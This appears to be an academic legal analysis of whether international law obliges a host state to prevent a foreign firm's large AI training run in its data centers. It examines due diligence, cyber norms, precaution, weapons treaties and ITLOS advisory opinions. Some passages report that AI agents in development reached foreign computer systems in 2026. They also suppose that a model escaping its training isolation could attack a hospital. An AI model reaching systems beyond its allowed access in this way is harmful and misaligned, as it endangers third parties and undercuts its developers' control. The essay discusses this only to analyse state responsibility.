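The broad view depends on a presumption that general rules apply to new things unless states make an exception. The International Court of Justice reasoned this way in 1996, when it held that the UN Charter's rules on the use of force apply whatever weapon a state uses. The older decisions also give the broad view some support. According to Ridings, arbitrators and judges before the Second World War applied due diligence to neutrality, to the safety of foreigners and diplomats, and to pollution. In all these fields, conduct in one state had harmed another state or its rights. Huber based the duty on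 the idea that a state which keeps other states out of its territory must protect their rights there itself, and that reason is not specific to pollution or neutrality.

Neil McDonald took the opposite view in the International and Comparative Law Quarterly in 2019, arguing that international law contains no general obligation of due diligence. In his view, states have to be diligent only where a particular rule requires it, and that rule determines how much care they must take. An accuser would therefore have to identify a rule that required State H to take care over F's training run, as well as show that H had been careless.

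The historical cases support the broad view less than they appear to. Treaties set out Britain's obligations in the Alabama case and required Canada to pay for damage from the smelter, while Huber was deciding who owned an island. Custom also depends on general practice, and if states accepted duties of care in four fields, that is evidence for those four duties but does not establish one that covers everything else. Governments have long allowed private businesses on their territory to do serious damage to other countries, such as banks that help foreigners hide income from their own tax authorities. The countries that lost revenue have mostly responded with pressure and new treaties, and have seldom claimed that the host was already in breach of a general duty to prevent harm.

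States have disagreed about whether the broad view applies to cyber operations, which are the closest thing to a test of it on a new technology. In 2015, according to UNIDIR, a UN group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let anyone use information technology to commit "internationally wrongful acts" from their territory. The Netherlands declared in 2019 that it regards due diligence as an obligation in its own right, and France, Germany and Japan have also treated it as binding. The United States replied in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and legal conviction needed for a general obligation. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have also expressed doubts about a binding rule in cyberspace. In June 2026, UNIDIR still counted among the open questions whether due diligence is legally binding, what a state must know, and how serious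 the harm must be.

Opponents of the broad view ask why governments would agree on a voluntary norm if the law already bound them. The objection is fair but not decisive, because states often repeat legal duties in political documents, and the UN experts accepted in 2021 that their norms exist alongside international law and do not replace it. The norm's reference to "internationally wrongful acts" is perhaps a bigger problem in a case like F's, because only a state, or another body with international obligations, can commit such an act in the strict sense. The experts wrote in 2021 that the norm also covers use by non-state actors, but they did not explain which obligations a private hacker would be breaking. The Corfu Channel wording avoids this problem because it refers to acts contrary to other states' rights, whoever commits them.

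The lack of agreement among states is the strongest objection to the broad view, since custom depends on what states accept and not on how well a rule would serve them. A court would still be unlikely to reject the Corfu Channel duty, which international judges and many governments have repeated for more than seventy years. It would more probably accept the duty and ask the accuser to name the right at stake. A state accusing State H would therefore gain little from the broad duty if it could only say the training was dangerous. It would need to identify a right that F's run infringed, or show a risk of significant harm of a kind the no-harm rule covers.

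### The ILC's current work

Ridings's first report for the International Law Commission (ILC), dated 4 March 2026, is mainly a survey. According to the ILC's outline, it covers material on due diligence from the late nineteenth century to the present and earlier work by the ILC and other legal bodies, and ends with issues for later reports. As UNIDIR summarises it, Ridings acknowledges that the legal character of due diligence is unclear. She proposes to look for elements common to general international law and to special fields, possibly including information technology.

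Ridings (2026), in *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, a lecture at Cambridge in February, observed that the International Court of Justice's climate opinion placed the duty to prevent environmental harm within the no-harm principle of the Corfu Channel case. But the Court did not say whether states owe a similar duty to prevent other harms to one another's rights and interests, so she considers the matter unsettled. The opinion can be read as allowing for a general duty, or as confining due diligence to a standard that applies once some other rule has created an obligation.

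The International Law Commission debated Ridings's report from 30 June to 6 July 2026, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026). On the last day, Oyarzábal complained that courts and governments had used the no-harm rule, the prevention principle and due diligence as if they were interchangeable. He proposed to treat the no-harm rule as the foundation, a broad obligation not to allow harmful activities within a state's jurisdiction or control. The prevention principle would elaborate that rule in environmental law, adding a threshold of significant harm and a requirement to assess environmental impact. Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state had complied.

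The Trail smelter in British Columbia can illustrate how these rules fit together. Under the no-harm rule, Canada may not let the smelter poison farmland in Washington State. The prevention principle requires Canada to act on the risk before damage occurs, for example by demanding an environmental assessment before the company builds taller stacks. If the fumes still cause damage, a court applies the due diligence standard by asking whether Canadian inspectors did what could reasonably be expected of them.

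If the ILC does not keep these ideas apart, it could end up repeating its Prevention Articles under a new title. Several states told the International Court of Justice in the climate proceedings that due diligence is broader than those Articles, extending beyond environmental harm and not requiring the harm to be significant. Oyarzábal did not endorse this position, but he wanted the ILC to explain how any broader duty would relate to the 2001 Articles. His scheme leaves room for a broader duty because it places the threshold of significant harm and the environmental assessment under the prevention principle, not under the no-harm rule on which that principle rests. But the scheme only classifies concepts, and a duty outside environmental law would still need state practice to support it.

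He was also wary of using environmental law as the model for other fields, although it has by far the most detailed rules on due diligence. Some of those rules may be too specific to pollution to work elsewhere. An International Law Association study group on due diligence had already run into this problem, and the association discontinued the group because it lacked a workable method of comparing fields.

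The ILC has not yet adopted any draft provision on due diligence. The UN General Assembly's Sixth Committee, which handles legal matters, debated the ILC's annual report from 26 to 28 October 2026, according to the committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). Oyarzábal wants Ridings's second report to move from surveying the material to proposing a framework. A finished text is probably years away and would not bind states by itself, although courts might rely on it as they have on the Articles on State Responsibility.

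Oyarzábal thought the first report had barely addressed whether the duty depends on territory at all. Huber derived the duty from control over land, but pollution of the high seas may not reach any neighbouring state, and a cyber operation can pass through many countries at once. The Institut de Droit International (2025), a private association of international lawyers, adopted a resolution in August 2025 that requires states to prevent harm to the environment in areas beyond national jurisdiction, and to exercise due diligence in doing so. Oyarzábal pointed out that the resolution deals with due diligence and sovereignty without referring to territory or boundaries.

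If lawyers came to define the duty by a state's power over the people responsible, State D would owe it too, because F has its headquarters there and must obey State D's laws. State H would still owe the duty, because the chips would be on its territory and only its officials could lawfully enter the building.

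## Does that duty already cover the training of an AI model?

If the agreement did not exist and another state, State N, complained about F's run under customary law alone, it would face three obstacles. The run might not injure anyone abroad. Its effects are mostly not physical, and the ILC's 2001 Prevention Articles cover only harm that comes about physically. The Corfu Channel duty protects other states' rights, but without a treaty State N may have no right that the run infringes. How serious these obstacles are depends on whether the harm occurs while the chips in State H are still running or after F has moved the finished model elsewhere.

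### Harm during the run

For most of the run, P's chips only do arithmetic on F's data, and the main physical effect is that they use electricity. A cluster of 36,000 B200 chips might draw about 60 megawatts, which adds up to roughly 60 gigawatt-hours over six weeks. If State H's power stations emit half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the run adds about 30,000 tonnes, less than a millionth of the world's annual emissions from fossil fuels. State H's duty to prevent environmental harm covers these emissions, but the duty would apply equally if the chips were rendering animated films, so it gives State N no ground to object to the model.

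F may also have copied books, photographs and personal details belonging to people in State N to use as training data. Those people might be able to sue F under copyright or privacy law. Their government would find it harder to complain, because a private firm's copying does not ordinarily infringe a right of the state.

State N has a much better case if the model acts on computers outside the data center. Developers now often let a model practice tasks during training, such as repairing a program or finding information on websites, and adjust its parameters based on how well it does. They usually confine this practice to an isolated set of machines. If the isolation fails, or F gives the model access to the internet, the model could break into a computer in State N during training. That would be a cyber operation from State H's territory, and governments have discussed for more than a decade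 what a state should do about such operations.

### The norm on cyber operations

In 2021 another UN group of experts, from 25 states, explained what the voluntary norm of 2015 involves. *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law* (Kenny, 2023) quotes the passage. The experts expect a state that is "aware of or is notified in good faith" of a wrongful act committed with information technology to take appropriate, available and feasible steps to detect, investigate and address the situation. They expect this whether the act starts on the state's territory or only passes through it.

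The experts did not expect governments to monitor all computer activity on their territory. Several governments have since said the same, including some that regard the duty as binding, such as Austria, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Ireland and Norway. The experts also wrote that notifying a state of an act does not by itself make the state responsible for it.

Under this norm, if State N's cyber security agency sent State H records showing that an attack on a hospital came from P's network addresses, State H should investigate. The simplest way would be to ask P which customer was using the machines at those addresses. If the attack was continuing, State H could order P to disconnect the machines. State H would not have to search P's data center for models that have escaped their isolation.

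### Is the duty binding?

Many governments have published their views on whether international law requires such steps. *Due diligence*, a web page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, collects them. The table sorts the reasonably clear ones.

| Position on due diligence in cyber operations | Governments |
|---|---|
| Binding | Austria, Costa Rica, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland, and the African Union in a common position |
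| Not established as binding | Britain, Israel, New Zealand, United States |
| Undecided, or asking for more clarity | Canada, Singapore |

CCDCOE also lists Australia among the supporters of a binding duty. That seems to overstate Australia's position, since its statement says that a state "should take reasonable steps" and does not clearly describe this as an obligation. In 2021, Singapore asked for more discussion of how, if at all, due diligence would apply in practice. The United States does not accept a general obligation, but it believes that a state must take reasonable steps once someone notifies it of harmful activity coming from its territory. In the hospital example, the American position would therefore probably lead to much the same request as the Dutch one.

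Kenny argues that no binding duty exists. Governments deliberately chose the words "voluntary, non-binding" in texts they negotiated line by line. In 2021, a UN working group open to all states could not agree to mention due diligence even in non-binding terms, so the chair put the language in a separate summary. Kenny knows of no case in which a state acted against a cyber operation because it believed a duty of due diligence required it to, and he notes that the states with the most advanced cyber capabilities do not recognise one. He also objects to the presumption that every general duty applies to a new activity until states agree otherwise. For example, a government that fails to prevent its banks from collapsing may set off a global financial crisis, but only non-binding standards govern that failure.

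Part of this argument has weakened since he made it. In December 2023 he described the supporters of a binding duty as mostly European, but the African Union, which has 55 member states, endorsed one the next month. Canada is undecided, but says that the agreement on a voluntary norm does not rule out a binding rule in customary law. The lack of state practice is a more serious problem for supporters of a binding duty.

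A second working group open to all states finished its talks in July 2025. It agreed to create a permanent UN forum on the security of information technology, known as the Global Mechanism. But it left the norm voluntary and did not settle whether states also have a binding duty.

### Would a binding duty apply to F's run?

If the supporters are right, State H could not excuse itself by pointing out that F's engineers work from State D and that nobody from F has ever entered State H. The supporters' statements are clear on this one feature of foreign-directed training. The Netherlands considers the location of the person behind an operation irrelevant, and says it could ask another country to shut down servers that someone was using to attack it. Norway says expressly that the duty covers people who remotely use computers on a state's territory.

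But nearly all these governments also limit the duty to operations that violate another state's rights, and most require serious consequences. Denmark excludes inconveniences and minor disruptions. The damage need not be physical. The Czech Republic, for example, would include serious interference with critical infrastructure such as health care. If a model in training disabled the hospital's computers, State N could probably meet these conditions. Showing that the model was very large, or that nobody knew what it would be able to do, would not meet them.

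The law on weapons suggests that a right against the training itself would be difficult to establish. When the International Court of Justice considered American complaints about Nicaragua's military build-up in its 1986 judgment on the contras, it held that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted the limit, by treaty or otherwise. If a government may acquire tanks that frighten its neighbours, it is hard to see why those neighbours would have a right against a private firm training a powerful model. A model also has many peaceful uses, which further weakens State N's case.

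China has used broader language. In a paper on sovereignty that CCDCOE dates to 2021, it wrote that no state shall knowingly allow its territory to be used for information technology activities that "undermine national security or interests". Read literally, this might cover training a model that gave one country a military advantage over another. But few governments would want to accept such a duty, because almost any successful technology company undermines some other country's interests. China's wording also differs from that of the states that rely on the Corfu Channel judgment.

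### AI agents that reached systems abroad in 2026

In 2026, AI agents that developers were still building or testing reached computer systems in other countries, including the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions by itself, such as running programs or opening websites.

Before 2026, a host state could have argued that an intrusion by an unfinished model was speculation, but that argument is now much weaker. A competent authority should treat such intrusions as a known hazard when a developer gives an agent tools and some route to the internet. If a similar agent running in P's data center caused serious damage in State N, State H could not plausibly claim that nobody had foreseen this type of harm.

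However, the incidents provide little evidence about the danger of exceeding a limit on computation. To create this risk, an agent must be able to operate tools and connect to other machines. A run of 10^26 FLOP on text alone, with no outside connection, would not create the risk while it lasted, but a much smaller run with a badly isolated agent could. The incidents therefore support a duty to ensure that developers contain their agents more than a duty to stop F's run because of its size.

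It is also uncertain whether reaching a government portal would trigger the duty. France considers that an intrusion into French computer systems can violate its sovereignty, but Britain does not accept that sovereignty creates a separate rule against cyber operations. Sovereignty also normally binds other states, whereas the agent here belongs to a private company. According to CCDCOE, the duty still covers operations by private parties if they have serious adverse consequences. A disruption that stopped patients from claiming payments might qualify, but merely opening a page probably would not.

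No government appears to have publicly accused another of breaching due diligence over these incidents. This is only weak evidence that governments thought there was no duty, since they may have been satisfied with the developers' response or may not have wanted to set a precedent that others could use against them. But customary law develops partly through such accusations and the replies to them, so the incidents have done little to settle the disagreement among states.

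### Harm after the model leaves

The harms people fear most from advanced AI would come from using a finished model, and F can easily take that model elsewhere. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a file of about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. F could copy it to State D on the last day of the training run, delete it from P's machines and end the lease.

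Suppose a criminal group in another country obtains the model a year later and uses it to attack State N's power grid. The attack comes from the computers on which the group runs the model. State N can ask the government of the country where those computers are to act, or the government of a country through which the attack passes. State H has nothing left to shut down, and its only connection with the attack is that the model was trained there.

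The Alabama case offers State N some support, because the arbitrators held Britain responsible for a ship that did its damage far from England. But the rule they applied came from a treaty and covered only warships. State N would need an equivalent rule for models, and would have to show that State H had reasons to expect an attack comparable to Britain's.

The ILC's commentary on the Prevention Articles gives an example that is less helpful to State N. A weapons store may explode and injure people across the border because of the physical properties of what it holds. The possible later use of the weapons in war does not count as a consequence of storing them. By the same reasoning, a fire at P's data center that sent toxic smoke into State N would be a consequence of running the chips, but later misuse of the model would not.

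States have also preferred specific treaties for dangerous products that one country makes and another uses. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, for instance, forbids a party to authorise a transfer of weapons if it knows they would be used for genocide or certain other grave crimes. Governments sometimes put existing duties into treaties, so this does not prove that customary law has no duty covering such products. But they would have had less reason to negotiate detailed rules if a general duty already made every manufacturing country responsible for later misuse.

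If F leaves the finished model on P's machines and offers it to customers from there, any attack a customer carries out with it would again come from State H's territory. Governments that accept a cyber duty would then expect State H to respond. But that duty would arise from the use of the model, and it would be the same if F had trained the model elsewhere.

### Coco and Dias on AI

Coco and Dias (2024) give the broadest account of existing duties in *'Handle with Care'*, which extends the patchwork of duties from their work on cyber operations to AI. They argue that international law already requires states to take care in the design, development and deployment of AI, so their argument could in principle cover training. Their argument relies chiefly on the Corfu Channel duty and the no-harm rule.

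One of their examples under the Corfu Channel duty is a company that uses facial recognition abroad on ethnic groups whose faces the system was not trained to recognise. They argue that the host state should know this may violate people's rights, because it is well documented that AI systems fail in conditions that differ from their training. That is reasonable for this example, but the harm here comes from using the system on people, and F's training run has not yet reached that stage.

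The no-harm rule is more promising for State N because, in their account, a risk is enough to trigger it. They rely on the ILC's view that a state must keep up with technological change and scientific developments, and that new knowledge may reveal a risk in an activity previously thought safe.

Coco and Dias also argue that the rule covers some non-physical harm, such as lost revenue after a boundary is drawn, anxiety about possible nuclear damage, and the cost of relocating people. These examples do not help State N much. People feel anxious about a nuclear plant because it might physically injure them, and governments usually relocate people for a similar reason. None of the examples resembles harm that consists entirely of what a computer program does to information.

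More recent statements by governments provide better evidence. Costa Rica said in 2023 that the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm covers non-physical harm, including harm through information technology, and gave disinformation campaigns and online incitement to violence as examples. Norway wrote in 2021 that due diligence applies to hazardous activities whatever their nature. Two statements still fall well short of general practice. The older treaties that Coco and Dias cite are ambiguous evidence. A 1936 convention, for example, required its parties to prevent war-inciting radio broadcasts from their territory. This shows that governments can treat harmful information as a transboundary problem, but also that they once thought they needed a special treaty to deal with it.

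According to Coco and Dias, a state breaches the no-harm rule only after the harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate for it. On this view, even if the rule applied, State N could urge State H to take precautions during F's run but could not yet accuse it of breaking the law. This would be a serious limitation if State N feared a harm that nobody could repair.

Procedural duties partly avoid this problem. In 2015 the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica should have assessed the environmental effects of a road along its river border with Nicaragua before building it, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant damage. State N might argue that State H should also have assessed the dangers of F's training run before it began. But Costa Rica's duty arose because the road posed a risk of significant environmental harm across the border. State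 N would first have to persuade a court to accept a comparable duty for the risks of an AI model.

Most of the examples in *‘Handle with Care’* concern uses of AI, such as intercepting private data or running disinformation campaigns. The example closest to training is a test of AI-powered robots in one state that causes significant harm in another. That example would cover a badly isolated agent, but not a model that harms nobody until F moves it elsewhere.

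The laws of war could require State H to act in a narrower case. All states must ensure respect for international humanitarian law, even in peacetime, and Coco and Dias take this to include preventing violations by private entities and foreign agents over whom a state has authority or reasonable influence. If State H could foresee that State D's army would use F's model to select targets unlawfully, it might have to use its influence over the data center to try to prevent this. The duty would depend on the model's expected use in an armed conflict, so it would apply equally to a small model. As with the genocide convention, a state breaches this duty only if the violation happens.

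### Precaution and the right to life

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the most direct argument that customary law already obliges states to regulate AI. It addresses the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Many experts take this risk seriously, but scientists disagree about how likely it is and even whether it exists, so the argument is designed to work without proof of the risk.

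Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law that also covers AI. They start from the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment. They add that treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety contain similar ideas.

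They then argue that precaution requires states to act, rather than merely allowing them to. In 2011, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an opinion on states that sponsor deep-sea mining companies. It held that due diligence requires such a state to take precautions if there are plausible indications of a risk, even when the science is incomplete. For AI, the warnings of leading researchers would be the plausible indications.

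The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life, which Druzin and colleagues also consider part of customary law. Human rights law doesn't directly bind a private developer like F, but it places positive obligations on states, meaning that they must take steps to protect people's lives from others. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, said in 2018 that this duty covers reasonably foreseeable threats and that a state can breach it even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied similar duties to dangerous activities, such as operating a waste site or a reservoir close to people's homes.

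Finally, the duty has to cover harm to people in other countries. In a 2017 advisory opinion on the environment, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if the activity that caused it originated in the state's territory or under its effective control. Druzin and colleagues apply this to any threat to life that comes from a state's territory. They conclude that governments must keep assessing AI's risks and create an effective system of laws to control them. For other dangerous activities, courts have expected such a system to cover licensing, operation, security and supervision.

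If this argument is correct, State H could not leave P's data center entirely unregulated. But its legal basis is weak, as some of the authorities in Druzin and colleagues' own footnotes show. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court or tribunal had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The organisation's appeals body had said in 1998 that the principle had yet to be authoritatively formulated, at least outside environmental law. The seabed chamber referred in 2011 to a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law, which implies that it was not yet fully part of it. All the international decisions that Druzin and colleagues cite as requiring precaution concern the environment, health or physical hazards.

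The Rio Declaration's wording also does not specify which measures a government must take, only that it may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. One government might license large training runs, another might require tests before a model's release, and a third might fund safety research. Druzin and colleagues deliberately leave the form of regulation to others. Their argument does not establish a limit of 10^26 FLOP or a duty to report a training run to other governments.

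Critics such as the American law professor John McGinnis object that the benefits of AI are certain, while its existential risk is speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. This is a good answer to the claim that precaution is always irrational, but it does not show that states have accepted precaution as law.

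The right to life helps State N less than it may seem to. The Human Rights Committee's general comments are influential, but they do not bind states as a treaty or a judgment would. Druzin and colleagues cite the Committee's 2022 decision on a complaint by Torres Strait islanders against Australia to show that a threat can count even if it lies 10 to 15 years ahead. The Committee considered rising seas over that period and found that Australia had violated other rights, but not the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to take protective measures. An accuser relying on a disputed forecast about AI would find it even harder than the islanders did to establish a violation of the right to life.

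The European cases involved physical dangers near identifiable people. The waste site exploded, and the reservoir flooded homes when its operators released water. An official could visit either place and see who was at risk. If a ministry in State H examined F's training run, it would be looking at a program whose abilities even F may not be able to predict, and whose potential victims could be anyone in the world.

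Human rights treaties also generally protect people within a state's jurisdiction, which normally means its territory. Courts disagree about when someone abroad comes within it. The Inter-American Court accepted that a state's control over the harmful activity is enough. The European Court of Human Rights took a much narrower view in April 2024, when it refused to hear a climate complaint by six young people in Portugal against more than thirty other European states because it did not accept that those states' emissions brought the applicants within their jurisdiction. Coco and Dias, who favour a broad reading of states' duties, write only that duties not to violate rights through AI extend "arguably abroad", where a state has functional control over people's enjoyment of their rights.

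Druzin and colleagues discuss the risk of extinction, which would kill the people of State H as well. State H would owe the duty to its own population, so jurisdiction poses little problem in that case. The jurisdictional limit matters more for lesser disasters, such as a cyberattack that kills patients only in State N.

Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese developers have rented advanced chips, are not parties to the Covenant, and no regional court of human rights covers Southeast Asia. An accuser would therefore have to rely on the right to life under customary international law. States widely accept that custom forbids governments to kill people arbitrarily, but it is much less clear that it also includes every duty to protect life that courts and committees have developed under particular treaties.

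Precaution may be more useful to a host government that wants to intervene. If State H stopped F's run, F or P might claim compensation under an investment treaty and argue that nobody had proved the model dangerous. Druzin and colleagues note that trade judges have allowed governments to protect health on the basis of qualified and respected scientific opinion, even when most scientists disagree. State H could defend its decision with the same reasoning, though it would still have to comply with its trade and investment treaties.

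## What would an agreement limiting AI training add?

A treaty could give State N a right it lacks under customary law, the right that no training run above a stated size take place in another party's data centers. Whether State H would be responsible for F's run would then depend mostly on a few words in the treaty, and the corresponding words in older treaties vary a lot.

### The law today

No treaty in force caps the computation in a training run. The most advanced binding text on AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Union ratified it in May 2026, according to *미국과 중국의 위험한 AI 질주... 빅테크들은 속도조절*, a September 2026 article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews. The United States signed the convention in 2024 but has not ratified it, and China cannot easily join. The convention covers risk management, independent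 oversight and remedies for people whose rights an AI system violates. It does not provide for monitoring AI research and development, so joining it would not oblige State H to find out how large F's run was.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and it places extra duties on developers who offer such a model in the EU. But it does not prohibit training one.

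Other recent steps do not bind states. Leaders and ministers from about 160 countries discussed AI at a UN meeting in July 2026 without concluding an agreement. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six American companies stated that they "believe" each company "should" adopt certain controls and audits, but nothing in the accord legally compels them to change their behaviour (Homeland Security Newswire, *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*). In September, Koh and Walton's *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026) called for urgent international legal efforts, but OhmyNews reported that the American and Chinese governments had dismissed calls to slow AI down.

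### The run becomes the event to prevent

If an agreement limited training runs to 10^26 FLOP, State N would no longer have to link F's run to an injury abroad, because the parties would already have decided that larger runs are unacceptable. State N would need to prove only that the run exceeded the limit and that State H breached a duty under the agreement.

Damage would matter only if the agreement required it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for example, makes states that sponsor deep-sea mining liable only if damage occurs. If an AI agreement included the same provision, anyone claiming compensation would again face the problem of proving harm.

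The timing of a breach would also change. Under Article 14 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. P's 36,000 chips would need roughly five weeks to perform 10^26 FLOP at 40% of their rated speed. If State H's officials cut the power in the fourth week, no prohibited run would have taken place. If negotiators wanted the breach to occur earlier, they would have to forbid starting a run designed to exceed the limit.

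### How weapons treaties deal with private persons

Negotiators of weapons treaties faced a similar problem, because a private laboratory or factory can make what a treaty forbids. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is not in force because several states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004, binds all UN members even though it is not a treaty.

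| Text | What a state must do | Where, or to whom, it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | Take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production and possession of biological weapons | Its territory, and anywhere under its jurisdiction or control |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | "Prohibit" private persons from doing what the Convention forbids to states, with criminal penalties | Its territory, other places under its jurisdiction, and individuals of its nationality anywhere |
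| Same article | "Not permit" such activity | Any place under its control |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, Article III | Take any necessary measures to "prohibit" private persons from carrying out nuclear explosions | Its territory, places under its jurisdiction or control, and individuals of its nationality anywhere |
| Resolution 1540 | "Adopt and enforce" effective laws that prohibit non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | All states, with no mention of territory in this duty |

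To "prohibit" something, a state must make it illegal. If State H's parliament passed a law against runs above 10^26 FLOP, with prison sentences for offenders, State H would have prohibited F's run even though F went ahead. A claim that State H had failed to enforce the law would need a different basis. The test-ban treaty treats prevention as a separate duty. Article III requires states only to prohibit private explosions, while Article I also requires them to prevent explosions in places under their jurisdiction or control.

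A duty to "prevent" prohibited training would require the state to act against the training itself, for example through inspections. Like the duty to prevent genocide, it would not necessarily make the state responsible whenever the prohibited conduct occurs. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires states to take "necessary measures", but not to guarantee that no private person will ever make a biological weapon.

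"Not permit" is the hardest of these terms to interpret. In ordinary speech, a landlord who does not know that a tenant is distilling whisky in the cellar has not permitted it. On that reading, State H permits a run only if its officials authorise or tolerate it. But "shall not permit" can also mean that the state must prevent the run. Article VII uses the phrase for places under a state's control, where the stricter reading is more reasonable because the state can usually decide what happens there.

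Resolution 1540 also requires states to enforce their controls. The Security Council adopted it soon after governments exposed a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology to Libya and other countries. A private factory in Malaysia had made centrifuge parts for Libya, apparently without knowing their purpose. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was poorly suited to a private supply chain because it deals mainly with what governments do. A state that hosts AI training directed by a foreign firm is in a similar position to Malaysia, except that the trained model can leave the country over a cable.

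The clauses' reach also depends on whether they refer to a state's territory, jurisdiction or control. P's data center is on State H's territory, so all these clauses would cover it. "Jurisdiction" is wider than "territory" and refers to a state's legal authority, which can extend to its registered ships and its companies' conduct abroad. "Control" refers to actual power over a place, with or without legal title. If State D had a data center on a military base in State H, the chips would be on State H's territory but under State D's control, and both states might have duties. F's remote control of rented machines would not have this effect, because the clauses concern places that a state controls.

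The home state clauses in the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties require a state to apply its prohibitions to its nationals abroad only if they are "natural persons", meaning human beings, so they would not cover F, which is a company. This gap would matter little while F's engineers work from State D, because the clause on territory covers them there, at least if directing a training run remotely counts as carrying it out. If F moved its engineers to a third country, State D would have to prohibit any who are its citizens from taking part, but it would have no equivalent duty concerning F itself.

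### What "ensure" means: the 2011 seabed opinion

"Ensure" sounds like the strictest word. The leading authority on its meaning is *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion on deep-sea mining by the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). The "Area" is the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, where a private company may mine only if a state sponsors it and it has a contract with the International Seabed Authority.

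In 2008 Nauru, a very small Pacific island state, sponsored such a company's application. It could not afford to mine the seabed itself, and it feared that an accident might cost more than it owned. Nauru proposed that the Authority's council put questions to the chamber, and the council did so in more abstract terms than Nauru had suggested. It asked what duties a sponsoring state has, how far the state is liable when the company breaks the rules, and what measures the state must take.

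The Law of the Sea Convention gives these states the "responsibility to ensure" that their companies comply. The chamber held unanimously that this is an obligation of conduct. A sponsoring state must use adequate means and make the best possible efforts, but it need not achieve compliance "in each and every case". The chamber explained that treaties often use "ensure" as a middle course between making a state liable for every violation by private persons, which would be unreasonable, and relying only on the rule that private conduct is not the state's own, which would be unsatisfactory. The French and Spanish texts, which use *veiller à* and *velar*, convey diligence more clearly than the English.

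The efforts must include laws, regulations and administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate" within the state's legal system. A contract between the state and the company is not enough, partly because other states may be unable to see it and could not rely on it. The measures can include active supervision, and the state must keep them under review. The chamber left the choice of policy to each state, but the choice must be reasonable and made in good faith. Riskier activities require greater care, and a measure that was once enough may become inadequate as knowledge advances.

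A state that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures is not liable for damage that the company causes. The chamber rejected both strict liability, under which a sponsor would be liable without any fault, and residual liability, under which the state would pay whatever the company could not. The state is liable only if there is damage and a claimant proves that the state's own failure caused it. Some victims may therefore not receive full compensation, and the chamber suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund for them. If a state fails in its duty but no damage follows, it has still broken the law, and customary law determines the consequences.

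The chamber also found that sponsoring states have "direct obligations", such as assisting the Authority and enabling victims of pollution to obtain compensation. A state that fails to meet one of these cannot rely on the exemption for states that took all necessary measures to make the company comply.

The chamber only partly accepted Nauru's argument about its limited means. The duties apply equally to rich and poor states, although the precautionary approach may require more of a state with greater scientific and technical capability. The chamber worried that if the duties were unequal, companies would set up in lightly regulated countries, which would become sponsoring states "of convenience". Data centers present the same risk, since a developer with a choice of hosts can rent in the country with the fewest inspectors.

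Unlike a sponsoring state, State H never vouched for F and may have had no dealings with it. P is a closer match for the mining company because it operates under State H's laws and probably needs its permits. The exemption from liability also comes from a specific provision of the Convention, so an AI agreement would not automatically contain it. Even so, the chamber did not base its reading of "ensure" on sponsorship alone. It also cited another article of the Convention, which requires states to take all measures necessary to ensure that activities "under their jurisdiction or control" do not pollute other states. If an AI agreement only required State H to "ensure" that no run above the limit took place, a court would probably ask what State H had done to prevent such a run.

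### Duties for the home state: the 2015 fisheries opinion

Four years later, the full Tribunal considered a case in which two states had power over the same private activity. Seven West African states were losing fish to foreign vessels fishing illegally in their exclusive economic zones, the waters where a coastal state controls fishing. *ITLOS Advisory Opinion* (Stephens 2015) describes most of the region's fisheries as fully exploited or over-exploited. The states' fisheries commission asked the Tribunal what a vessel's flag state, the state where it is registered, must do about illegal fishing in another country's waters.

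The Tribunal held that the flag state must take necessary measures, including enforcement, to ensure that its vessels obey the coastal states' fishing laws. vLex's *Request for Advisory Opinion by SRFC* summarises this as an obligation of due diligence. The flag state can be liable if it breaches that obligation (Becker 2017, *Request for an Advisory Opinion Submitted by the Sub-regional Fisheries Commission (SRFC)*), but a vessel's violation is not enough by itself. The coastal state keeps the primary responsibility for managing the fish in its zone (see also van der Marel, *ITLOS issues its Advisory Opinion on IUU Fishing*).

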